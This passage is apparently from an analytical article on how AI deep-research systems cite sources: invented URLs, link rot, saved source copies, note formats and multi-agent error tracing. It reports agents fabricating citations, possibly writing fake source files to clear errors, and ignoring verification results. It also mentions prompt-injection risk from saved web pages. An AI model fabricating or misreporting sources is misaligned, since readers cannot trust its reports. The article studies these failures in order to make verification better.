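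If the same held for cited pages, every dead page with a copy would imply roughly one more without a copy. For Gemini Deep Research, about 5 percentage points would move from "invented" to "dead", leaving about 8% invented. For OpenAI Deep Research and the two Claude models, dead pages would account for every address without a copy, so these systems may not have invented any. This correction is probably too large, since the pages that search engines favour are likely to be better archived than a random sample. Still, it makes it hard to accept Rao and colleagues' description of their rates as a lower bound. They argue that they undercounted because they left out ambiguous responses, but when they opened 600 addresses with such responses from ExpertQA in a real browser, only 11% were dead.

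By contrast, the Wayback Machine had no copies of the roughly 109 failed addresses from the four GPT models in the table. If those had been real pages, dozens should have had copies. Rao and colleagues infer that the models made them all up, which is the most likely explanation. The lookup may also have been faulty, for example if a tracking code at the end of each address kept the archive from matching it.

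In future, a missing copy will be even weaker evidence that an article never existed. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive*, reports that major publishers are blocking the Wayback Machine to keep AI companies from training on their articles. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that the practice has spread to local news. According to the Internet Archive, the publishers that explained their decision to reporters had no direct evidence that AI companies were taking articles from the Wayback Machine. With the Wayback Machine blocked, a real article that one of these outlets publishes today and deletes next year may leave no public trace.

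### Having the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that runs this test on any address. It returns one of four labels: live (code 200), dead (code 404 with a Wayback copy), likely hallucinated (404 without a copy), or unknown (anything else). They gave three models urlhealth as a tool for 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so that each model could check its links and replace the bad ones.

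The share of non-resolving addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% with GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a large improvement for such a small program, though the figures somewhat overstate it. The detailed results for GPT-5.1 show 0.6% of addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, which doesn't fit the claim that all three models ended below 1%, although the breakdown may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. Between 10% and 20% of addresses stayed "unknown", mostly because sites blocked the check. Some of the improvement may also have come from the models citing fewer addresses than before. GPT-5.1 went from about 46 per question to 11.

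The tool's usefulness also depends on whether the model acts on the results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. Of its final links, 7.5% still failed.

A live label is also weak evidence that a cited page exists. Zhang requested random, nonexistent pages from about 1,500 websites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned code 200, often with an error message or the homepage. urlhealth would label an invented address on one of those sites as live.

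### How quickly cited pages die and change

Even if every citation is correct on the day of writing, the cited pages may later change or disappear. The Pew study that the Internet Archive re-examined found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. In October 2026, Zhang requested 4,795 addresses that AI systems had cited to support answers in the original ExpertQA dataset from 2023. Based on status codes, 11.8% were dead. The share that no longer had the cited content rose to 16.0% when Zhang included pages that returned 200 but showed an error, a placeholder or something unrelated.

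Estimates of how often pages change vary widely because studies count different things. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which more than 75% of the web references in scholarly articles led to content that had changed since the citation. But most changes don't affect the claim. Zhang looked only at cases where the page supported the claim in 2023 and still loads properly, and found that the page no longer supported the claim in 5.8% of them.

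If Zhang had treated every response with code 200 as the cited page, that figure would have been 21.9%, because a page showing a robot test doesn't support any claim about insurance or medicine. The same mistake can affect a benchmark that downloads cited pages again, as DeepResearch Bench does, because a citation can fail when the judge gets a block page instead of the source.

Overall, Zhang's program could check only 40.5% of the claims against a live page with its content. A person with a browser could have checked more, since many of the other sites were just blocking the program. Still, the difficulty of checking live pages is the best practical reason to save a copy. The copy preserves what the system read, so a checker three years later can tell whether the claim was wrong from the start or the page has changed since.

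### When a saved file rules out an invented address

Suppose only the downloading software can create source files. Each time it receives a page, it writes the text, address and date to a new file. A second program rejects any citation whose path doesn't lead to one of these files, and takes the address for the reference list from that file.

The model can still make up an address and ask the software to fetch it. If the request returns nothing, no file is saved, and any citation to that address fails the second program's check. Every address in the finished report must therefore have returned something when the system requested it. This holds however the model behaves, which makes it a stronger guarantee than urlhealth's. Rao and colleagues note that earlier systems that could cite only pages from a fixed collection, or pages they had visited, couldn't invent addresses for the same reason.

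Without the path check, the model can cite `sources/allianz_results_2024.md` when no such file exists. If the model can write to the folder, it can create the missing file and fill it with text from its training. It may do this only to clear a "file not found" error, with no intent to deceive. If the model itself types the address into the report, it can get the address wrong even when the file is genuine.

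FS-Researcher, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, doesn't meet these conditions. The agent that checks the paths can also edit files, and the paper mentions no lock on the `sources/` folder. Making that folder read-only for the agent would be a small change.

A saved file would show only that a server responded to the address. If a site returns status 200 for every address, an invented one would produce a source file containing the site's homepage, so the downloading software needs a test like Zhang's to catch this. The rule also covers only the addresses that the report cites. A genuine page can mention a book that doesn't exist, and the model can repeat the reference and cite the page. The path check doesn't test whether the file supports the claim, either.

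### Faithful copies of false pages

A saved source can still be wrong. It may be an advertisement, an outdated summary, a deliberate fake or, increasingly, the work of another language model. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. Much of this text may be accurate, and some of it is human writing that a model only polished. But if a page's author used a model that added an unsupported figure, a research system that cites the page gives that figure a real source.

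*DRNOISE* (2026) tests how a single false document affects an agent's answers. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each with a set of fictional business records that together determine one right answer. One task is to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single record names that supplier, so the agent has to combine certificates with delivery logs, which it can do by two separate routes. *DRNOISE* runs each task twice, first with the original records and then with the same records plus one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

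| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Right answers that became the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four models that were good at the tasks lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. A different agent framework with GPT-5.4 lost 48.

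GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in each of its 100 runs with the false document. But it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete set of records for either route in only 16 tasks, down from 45. A simple model in the paper shows how stopping early leads to false answers. If refuting a false claim takes *m* further steps, and the agent stops with probability *s* before each one, it gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. With a 20% chance of stopping and five steps, that probability is 67%, even for an agent that never makes a mistake once it has the evidence.

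Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Specifically warning it to check summaries against records raised the score to 67, but whoever wrote that warning knew how the test was designed to mislead the model. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post instead of a trade review also helped, though GPT-5.4 still switched to the false answer on 54% of the tasks it had previously got right. Presenting the claim as an official audit made no real difference.

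These tasks are harsher than ordinary research because the truth is scattered while the falsehood is stated outright. On the real web, someone has often stated the truth outright too. When *DRNOISE* replaced one set of records with a direct true report, GPT-5.4's score rose to 63. When the model received all the records at once along with the false document, it scored 91. This is mildly encouraging for systems that gather evidence before they write. But a knowledge base helps the writer this way only if the agent that builds it collects the records, and the agents in *DRNOISE* tended to stop once they had a ready-made answer. The citation rule would not have helped them, because the false document was a real file that fully supported the false claim.

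### Risks of keeping the copies

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a store of web pages may hold sensitive or copyrighted material, and that attackers may use malicious pages to try to influence the agent. A web page can contain instructions aimed at a language model, and every agent that later opens a saved copy is exposed to them. Removing the writer's web tools limits what such instructions could achieve, but they could still distort the report. Personal details are also a problem because they remain in the saved copy after the website has taken the page down.

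Copyright mostly affects who can see the archive. A company may be able to keep full articles for its own checks but have no right to publish them. Its readers then get only the web addresses, and the pages may have changed or disappeared since the company saved them.

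## What a note should contain: summaries, extracts and exact quotations

The model that writes a report works mostly from notes, which are much shorter than the source pages, so the system's designer has to decide what to include in each note. That choice also determines how much of the checking an ordinary program can do and how much needs a language model or a person.

### One paragraph, four notes

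Suppose a saved page contains this invented paragraph:

> In 2024 the institute surveyed 412 dairy farms in Bavaria. Farms with milking robots reported 9% more milk per cow than farms without them. Larger farms were more likely to own robots, which may explain part of the gap. On farms with fewer than 40 cows, yields did not differ.

An agent could write any of these notes from it:

| Format | The note | What it loses | What a program can check |
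|---|---|---|---|
| Free summary | "Milking robots raise milk yields by about 9%, mainly on larger farms." | The survey, its place and date, and the other explanation for the gap | The cited file exists and contains "9%" |
| Single-claim note | "In a 2024 survey of 412 dairy farms in Bavaria, farms with milking robots reported 9% more milk per cow than farms without them." | The other explanation and the exception for small farms | The cited file exists and contains the three numbers |
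| Exact quotation with position | "Farms with milking robots reported 9% more milk per cow than farms without them." Characters 60–139. | Place, date, number of farms and both qualifications | Characters 60–139 of the file are exactly these words |
| Quotation plus summary | The same quotation, plus "Survey of 412 Bavarian farms, 2024. Larger farms own robots more often. No difference below 40 cows." | Little except the wording of the qualifications | The quotation, but not the summary |

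The free summary is the easiest to read, but it is wrong. The survey found a difference between two groups of farms, and the summary presents this as an effect of the robots, although the source offers another explanation. The note would still pass any simple automated check, because the file exists and contains "9%".

The single-claim note is accurate, and it specifies the farms and the year clearly enough for an LLM judge to compare it with the source. But cutting a paragraph into single claims separates the finding from its caveats. Even if the agent writes another note about farm size, the writer may open only one of them.

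An exact quotation is the only one of these that a program can verify completely, by comparing two strings of characters. But a genuine quotation can still mislead. A writer who sees only this sentence doesn't know that the farms were Bavarian or that size may explain the gap.

Adding a summary to the quotation restores the context, but the summary is as hard to check as any other. An LLM judge that compares the summary with the quotation alone should reject "412 Bavarian farms", because those words come from the sentence before the quoted one. The simplest fix is to quote the whole paragraph, which is only 276 characters long.

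### Letting software copy the words

A model that types out a quotation can get it wrong or make it up, as happened with the judge's words in Deloitte's report. A program can catch this afterwards by searching the source file for the quotation. Alternatively, the model can give the passage's position in the source file, and software can copy the text.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has sold a service of this kind, the Citations API, since January 2025. A developer sends documents along with a question, and the service returns an answer with pointers into those documents. A pointer gives the passage's start and end positions in plain text, or its page numbers in a PDF. The service extracts the quoted words directly from the document. For the sentence about milking robots, it would return 59 and 139, because it counts characters from zero and marks the end as the position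 just after the last character.

This rules out misquotation and pointers to passages that don't exist, but it doesn't ensure that the passage supports the sentence it accompanies. Each pointer also works only for one version of the file. If the agent downloads the page again and a new banner has added a line at the top, every position shifts and the pointers lead to the wrong words. Storing a hash of the file next to the pointer would make the change detectable.

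### VeriTrace's evidence records

Each note in *VeriTrace* combines a quotation with a summary. A planning model selects what to search for and lists criteria that the results should meet. A second model, the reader, then processes each page and, for every criterion the page meets, returns a one-sentence answer and a passage of 200 to 500 characters copied from the page. If a figure comes from a table, the reader must copy the full row and the column headings, which guards against assigning a number to the wrong column. A page that only advertises data behind a login doesn't meet a criterion, because it contains no value that the report could cite.

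For the dairy paragraph, the stored record might hold:

- the quotation, here the whole paragraph;
- a summary: "Farms with robots reported 9% more milk per cow in a 2024 survey of 412 Bavarian farms";
- the criterion: "measured difference in yield, with figures";
- the web address of the page;
- the number of the search task that found it.

The minimum length is a more useful rule than it looks, because any run of whole sentences from this paragraph that reaches 200 characters must include the caveat about farm size. That is partly luck, since in another text the caveat might be three pages away.

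VeriTrace writes its report in three steps. One model drafts an outline and assigns parts of the collected material to each section. Another plans the section as a list of points, each tied to two to five evidence records. The section writer then receives only those points and their quotations. Afterward, a program deletes any citation to a record outside that set and logs the deletion. In one published run, on how the world's wealthiest governments invest, the store held 594 records and the report made 52 points in eight sections. The log shows that the software removed reference 64 from a planned point about Norway because that record did not belong to the section.

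The arrangement has some weaknesses. The model that plans the points receives summaries and criteria but no quotations, so each claim has its wording and references before a quotation appears. If the quotation doesn't fully support the claim, the writer has to detect the mismatch and depart from its plan. The writer's prompt also includes the summaries and up to 15,000 characters of earlier sections with the citations removed, so the writer can take a fact from these instead of from a quotation. The program that deletes citations checks only whether a record belongs to the section, not whether it supports the claim.

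It is also unclear whether anything checks the quotations against the source pages. According to the paper, findings without an exact quotation never enter the store. But its published prompts rely on the reader model to enforce this, along with a second model that compares each answer with its quotation. If the reader model invented a quotation that fitted its answer, that comparison would not reveal it.

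In the run on government investment, the planning model's log contradicts the finished report. According to the log, NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has no numerical threshold for excluding coal companies. According to the report, which cites the fund's guidelines, NBIM excludes companies with more than 30% of their revenue from thermal coal. Someone with the evidence record could quickly settle the matter by reading the quotation, but the paper doesn't print it or mention the conflict.

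VeriTrace's reported gains are in report quality. When every system used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, VeriTrace scored 52.60 on RACE, which does not assess citations, against 50.77 for the next best system. Most of the difference came from the insight score. VeriTrace's citation accuracy was 68.46% with that model and 73.28% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 76.17% for FS-Researcher with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But with DeepSeek, VeriTrace produced about 236 supported citations per report, more than any other system in the comparison.

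These figures show that a system can store a quotation for every finding and still have more than a quarter of its citations fail. But the systems used different models, so the figures don't show whether the quotations helped.

### WebWeaver's looser evidence

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from Alibaba that also ties evidence to sections. When the system opens a page, a language model produces a short summary and a set of extracts, such as quotations and data points. The summary goes to the planner, which uses it to decide what to search for next, and the extracts go into a store called the memory bank. The planner keeps revising its outline as it searches, and lists the ID numbers of the relevant extracts under each heading. The writer fetches the extracts for one section and writes it, and those extracts are removed from its context before it starts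 the next. This should keep facts about one subject out of a section about another.

A "data point" doesn't have to be in the source's own words, so a program can't verify it by matching text. Li and colleagues also describe the contents of the store inconsistently. In one passage the writer retrieves extracts, and in another it retrieves the raw pages. This matters because a writer with the raw page could still find the sentence about farm size.

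VeriTrace reports a citation accuracy of 78.25% for WebWeaver with a larger Qwen model, which is higher than both of the figures for VeriTrace itself. So the stricter format has not yet shown an advantage in citation accuracy.

### How often notes misstate their sources

*Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns scientific papers into single-claim notes and holds about 1.4 billion claims. For each paper, a language model first lists the questions and conclusions, then reconstructs the reasoning behind each conclusion. Finally, it rewrites the conclusions and premises so that each makes sense outside its original paragraph.

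Huang and colleagues audited the 3,904 items that the system had extracted from 100 randomly chosen papers. An LLM judge compared each item with the paper's full text, and experts in the field reviewed the ones it flagged. The experts confirmed hallucinations in about 38 items (0.97%), or one for every two or three papers.

Most of the confirmed errors were errors of meaning. Huang and colleagues list correct numbers attached to the wrong object, miscounts, reversed directions, and statements wrongly attributed to an experiment. A note on the dairy paragraph with such errors might attach the 9% to farms with fewer than 40 cows, or say that the farms without robots produced more milk. A program that looks for "9%" in the source would miss both errors, but a reader with the quotation beside the note would probably catch them.

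The true rate is probably higher than 0.97%, because the experts never saw the items the judge passed. Huang and colleagues don't report how many errors the judge misses. Scientific papers are also tidier than most web pages, since they state their conclusions outright and contain no cookie notices. Even a rate several times higher would be low compared with the failure rates of citations in finished reports. Current models seem to be good at recording a single claim from a single document.

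Summarising a whole study is harder. In 2025 the philosopher Uwe Peters and the physician Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies did not help, and seemed to make them overgeneralise more.

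The typical fault is a small change in wording, as when "Farms with robots reported more milk", a finding about the farms in one survey, becomes "robots increase milk yields", a claim about robots in general. A checker looking for made-up facts may miss the change because nothing in the second sentence is invented, but that sentence is unsupported under the "According to P, s" test.

The difference in format could explain why the two results differ. A single-claim note has room for the date, the place and the number of farms, which a summary leaves out to stay short. Huang and colleagues also store the conditions under which a claim holds, and the weakest point of each argument, as separate items linked to the claim. Their entry for *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, records that its translation results came from single runs without confidence intervals,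 which a summariser would probably omit.

There is some evidence that notes like these also improve citations. When Huang and colleagues gave a writing model these structured notes for the papers it had retrieved, its citation F1 score on a set of scientific questions rose by just over five points in each of two tests. F1 combines citation accuracy and recall.

### How much of the source the writer should see

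If a short note can mislead, the alternative is to show the writer more of the source. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested this with a model small enough to run on a laptop. The study turned the title and abstract of each of 63 recent machine learning papers into a research question. The model answered each question with a short cited brief, based on documents from a fixed collection of 1,062. Chaganti varied how many characters of each document the model saw, and whether the documents came from a search or were the "gold" documents cited by the original paper.

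The table gives the share of cited claims that their sources supported, according to an automated judge:

| Characters shown per source | Documents from search | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.446 | 0.367 |
| 800 | 0.554 | 0.513 |
| 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.524 |
| 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.580 |

Support rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with documents from search and from 0.37 to 0.58 with gold documents. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. A second judge from a different family of models also found the rise. Support was probably lower with less text because a model that has seen only the first few sentences of a paper guesses at the rest and cites the paper for its guess.

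Even with 1,500 characters, about two in five cited claims still failed. More than half of the sentences had no citation, and this measure does not count them. The extra text also did not help the model choose its sources. When it relied on search, it cited about 40% of the gold papers however long the text was.

Chaganti also cites earlier work that points the other way. In one study, replacing selected snippets with full pages made citations worse, and in another, small models used evidence less well when it was inside a long text. These findings are compatible with Chaganti's because the 400 characters in that test were the first 400 of the document, whereas a good extract is a passage chosen because it contains the evidence. Cutting off a document at a fixed length is a poor way to make a note. A test of one 4-billion-parameter model also can't establish how much text the far larger models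 in commercial systems need.

### Notes that a model keeps rewriting

The notes discussed so far either serve one report or are never revised. In *LLM Wiki* (April 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed a personal encyclopedia that a language model writes and maintains for months or years. Karpathy argues that ordinary retrieval makes the model piece the same knowledge together again for every question, while a wiki would keep the result.

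The pattern has three layers. Raw sources go into a folder that the model may read but not change. The wiki is a folder of text files containing summaries and pages on people, organisations and ideas. A separate file sets out conventions for the model. When the user adds a source, the model reads it, writes a summary and revises the pages it affects, perhaps 10 to 15 of them. When the user asks a question, the model answers from the wiki and can file a good answer as a new page. From time to time it also runs a check, which Karpathy calls "lint", for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that nothing links to.

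Karpathy doesn't require statements in the wiki to cite their sources, although answers to questions should have citations. The lint check doesn't compare pages with the raw files either. The proposal is deliberately loose, so it may leave these details to the user, but they determine whether anyone can trust the result. One commenter asked how to stop repeated rewriting from removing nuance or turning a hallucination into accepted fact, and suggested tying claims to exact quotations from the raw files.

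Nous Research's *Llm Wiki* is a ready-made version for the company's Hermes agent and adds some of what Karpathy left out, including a hash for each raw file. On pages that draw on three or more sources, if a paragraph's claims come from a particular source, the model should end it with the path of that source's file. Pages with one source need only a list at the top, and the instructions don't cover pages with two. The lint check covers about a dozen items, including broken links, missing tags and overlong pages, but not whether a source supports the paragraph that cites it.

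### The Error Book

Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, built and tested a wiki of this kind at Tencent. Their system compiles documents into linked pages, and an agent answers questions by searching the pages and following the links. On a benchmark of questions about Chinese essays, it beat the strongest alternative by 8.9 points when an answer needed four or more documents, but lost by 2.3 points when the answer was in a single document. Ming and colleagues attribute the loss to fine details that the pages sometimes leave out.

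They found seven kinds of error in the pages that the model wrote, and designed an "Error Book" to deal with them. After each batch of documents, programs look for structural faults, such as a link to a page that doesn't exist. A language model looks for facts that the cited source doesn't support, and checks a sample of related pages for contradictions. The system records the apparent cause of each error and turns it into a rule, such as never linking to a page missing from the index. It adds the rules from open entries to the prompt for later batches. Programs repair structural faults straight away, while a model periodically repairs content errors. The system closes an entry when a re-check no longer finds the error.

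Unsupported facts made up 5.8% to 12.7% of the errors found in four wikis, and contradictions between pages made up another 1.9% to 7.3%. Because these are shares of errors, they don't measure what proportion of the wikis' facts lacked support. They may also reflect which errors are easy to find, since a program will catch every broken link but a model looking for unsupported facts will miss some.

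Without the Error Book, answers to three sets of questions scored 3.4 to 4.0 points lower on a 100-point scale, which suggests that regular repair is worthwhile. But about four fifths of the errors in those wikis were broken links and malformed references, which would hinder an agent that navigates by links even if every fact were right. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from checking that claims were supported.

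The pages are hard to audit. Ming and colleagues print one about John V, a sixteenth-century prince of Anhalt-Zerbst. It has six bullet points about his life and family, and lists two sources at the bottom, a digest of an article about John and a digest of an article about his son. No bullet point has its own citation, so a reader who doubts the name of John's mother may have to open both. Ming and colleagues also define an unsupported fact as one that the cited digest doesn't support, so a mistake in the digest could go undetected.

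### What repeated editing does to a document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how well documents hold up when a model edits them repeatedly. Judging such edits normally requires a correct version of every intermediate document, so they used pairs of instructions that cancel out. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document.

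They ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on real documents from 52 fields, and scored how closely the content of the result matched the original, ignoring harmless changes. In a recipe, for example, 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g, but 800 g doesn't.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
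| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, compared with about 50 across all 19. The damage tended to be a few serious errors in otherwise intact text, which makes it easy to overlook. Models did better on code than on prose.

Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read, write and process files. The models scored about six points worse on average than they did without the tools, partly because they mostly rewrote whole files anyway. The tools were basic, and better ones might help.

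A wiki should degrade less than these documents did. The test used demanding edits that reorganise everything, while a typical wiki update adds a sentence or changes a figure. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 shows how quickly this ability was improving. But a popular wiki page could go through far more than 20 edits, and nobody would have the original to compare it with.

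### Whether a citation survives an edit

Laban and colleagues did not study citations, and neither they nor Ming and colleagues measured how many still hold after repeated edits. The ways in which they can break are easy to construct, though. Suppose the wiki has the single-claim note about Bavarian farms, which cites `bavaria_survey.md`. A new source, `dutch_trial.md`, reports a trial in which robots made no difference to yields. The model merges the two:

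"Milking robots raise yields by up to 9%, though results vary between countries." [`bavaria_survey.md`, `dutch_trial.md`]

Both files exist and both are relevant. But neither compares countries, and the survey no longer appears as a survey. A month later, the model shortens the page:

"Milking robots raise yields by up to 9%." [`bavaria_survey.md`, `dutch_trial.md`]

Now the page cites the Dutch trial for a claim that the trial contradicts. Each edit looked reasonable, and a program that checks for missing citations and broken paths would have found no errors after any of them. Markers at the end of paragraphs, as in Nous Research's version, are even more fragile. If the model splits a paragraph in two, the first half loses its source. If it adds a sentence before the marker, the citation appears to cover that sentence too, whether or not the source supports it.

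Rewording alone is less dangerous than merging, because the citation still belongs to a single claim. But small changes add up. A survey's "reported 9% more" can become "produced 9% more" and then "gained 9%", which is a very different claim from the survey's.

A quotation doesn't prevent any of this, but it gives the next check a fixed text to compare against. It is probably safest to store the evidence separately from the prose. The evidence records, with their quotations and addresses, would never change once stored. The model could rewrite the pages many times, but it would work from the records each time instead of from its previous wording, so an error in one version would be unlikely to carry over into the next.

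Parts of this already exist. VeriTrace cannot delete a stored quotation, and when two findings conflict it records both claims and the reason for preferring one. Huang and colleagues give each claim an identifier computed partly from its exact text, so a reworded claim counts as a new one. Their system merges two claims only if they match exactly, and links similar ones without merging them. This leaves many near-duplicates, which a wiki is meant to remove.

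## Where support is lost between the source and the report

A claim can lose its support when a model writes a note from a source, and again when a model turns the note into a sentence in the report. As a hypothetical example, suppose the sources support 95% of the notes and the notes support 90% of the sentences. A sentence based on one note then has a 0.95 × 0.90 chance, or about 86%, of being supported at both steps. For a sentence that needs three notes, the chance falls to 0.95³ × 0.90, or about 77%, because the sources must support all three.

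This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Three notes from the same badly converted page are likely to be right or wrong together, which would bring the figure for three-note sentences back towards 86%. But a sentence that combines three notes is harder to write than one that repeats a single note, so 90% may be too high. The calculation also assumes that the writer never corrects a bad note.

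There is some evidence for that last assumption. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a model rewrite briefs of twelve invented facts six times, showing it only the previous version each time. In some runs, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third rewrite, and the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the format of the message. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but a better one couldn't have restored the right name, because nothing else in the brief gave it. Similarly, a report writer that reads only the notes usually can't correct an error in them.

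When nobody tampered with the brief, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six steps with a strong model, compared with 61% to 82% with the tiny model. But Zeng had told the models to pass on the complete brief. Agents in a research system have to select, merge and shorten what they pass on, and some of them run on small models.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Citation recall can show that a sentence lacks support, but not which agent is responsible. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the responsible agent in MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the top three systems on DeepResearch Bench's open-source leaderboard in May 2026.

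The three systems divide the work in similar ways. A search component returns extracts or summaries, researchers turn these into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the chapters that the orchestrator then edits. The researchers in AI-Q and MS-Agent record the sources of their notes, so both systems fairly closely resemble a citation-grounded knowledge base.

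They use very different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 as its orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for notes and chapters, and GPT-5 nano for summaries. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything.

Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, not with the original web pages. An LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) copies out the passages in the inputs that support a sentence, and the method confirms that they appear there word for word. It then looks for four errors, in this order:

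1. *Hallucination.* The passages don't fully support the sentence.
2. *Uncited input reliance.* They support it only with the help of a passage that has no citation.
3. *Uncited output.* The passages have citations, but the sentence has none. For example, AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased a remark from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation that was in the note.
4. *Insufficient citations.* The sentence has some citations but not all the ones it needs. An AI-Q researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that gives the investment but not the percentage.

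The test stops at the first error, so a sentence that is both invented and uncited counts only as a hallucination. It also does not check whether the inputs are correct, so an agent that repeats a false note along with its citation passes.

Graduate students checked the method on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two of them labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The method's verdict matched theirs 76% of the time, and it picked the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. After correcting for chance, its agreement with the students was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 among the students themselves. Perhaps a quarter of the individual verdicts are therefore wrong, so the method should still detect large differences between agents but may be unreliable for small ones.

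### One document or several

The table gives the share of sampled items that contained an error. The samples come from 20 of the benchmark's tasks, and each figure is based on 110 to 200 items.

| What the agent wrote | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
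| Researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| The orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made few errors, and nearly all the others made many. The test accounts for part of this gap because neither extracts nor one-page summaries can lack a citation. An extract can fail only by omitting needed context, and a summary of one page automatically has that page as its source. But 79% of the errors in the notes from AI-Q's researcher agents were hallucinations, so about 56% of the sampled sentences contained something that the agents' inputs didn't support.

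The choice of model matters too, but it can't explain the whole gap. In MS-Agent, the weakest model wrote the nearly faultless summaries, and a stronger one wrote the notes with errors in almost half their sentences. TrajectoryKit used the same model for both jobs, and its error rate still rose from 14.9% to 50.0%. Merging documents therefore seems hard in itself. The low rates for single documents also fit the audit of single-claim notes in the previous section, where experts confirmed hallucinations in about 1% of them.

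### Why most errors lead back to the orchestrator

The finished reports did badly. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

Hirsch and colleagues traced each failed sentence backwards, starting with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had made an error, they assigned the failure to it and stopped. Otherwise they checked the agent that had written the supporting passage, and continued backwards in this way until they found an error or reached a web page.

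In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator and only 14.8% with the researchers, although the researchers made errors more than twice as often. This is partly because of the stopping rule. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, only the orchestrator's error counts, so the notes behind the sentences in the 84.7% may also have been wrong. Much of what the researchers write also never reaches the report. The orchestrator handles the citations last, so no later agent can restore the ones it drops. About 70% of its errors concerned citations, most often a sentence with none, and the other 30% were hallucinations.

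The longer traces are also less certain. If each verdict is right 76% of the time and the mistakes are independent, two verdicts in a row are both right only 58% of the time. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 2,790 runs by research agents, mostly on questions with short answers, and then tested automatic auditors on 1,000 of the runs. The best auditor found the first error in only 24.1% of them, though finding an error somewhere in a long log is harder than a single local test.

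Wang and colleagues' findings support the view that writing is risky. Agents made many more errors per step when making decisions or writing up the answer than when searching. Errors also appeared in 36.9% of successful runs, so a correct answer is weak evidence of sound research.

Some false claims went all the way from search to report. In one AI-Q run, a search service's summary claimed that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages it summarized contained this claim. A researcher repeated it with the URLs of real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report with those citations. Both the researcher and the orchestrator passed their local tests. In another run, a researcher invented a set of commands for Google's cloud software and cited the official manual. The orchestrator condensed them into a vague sentence about scheduled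 limits, which made the invention harder to spot.

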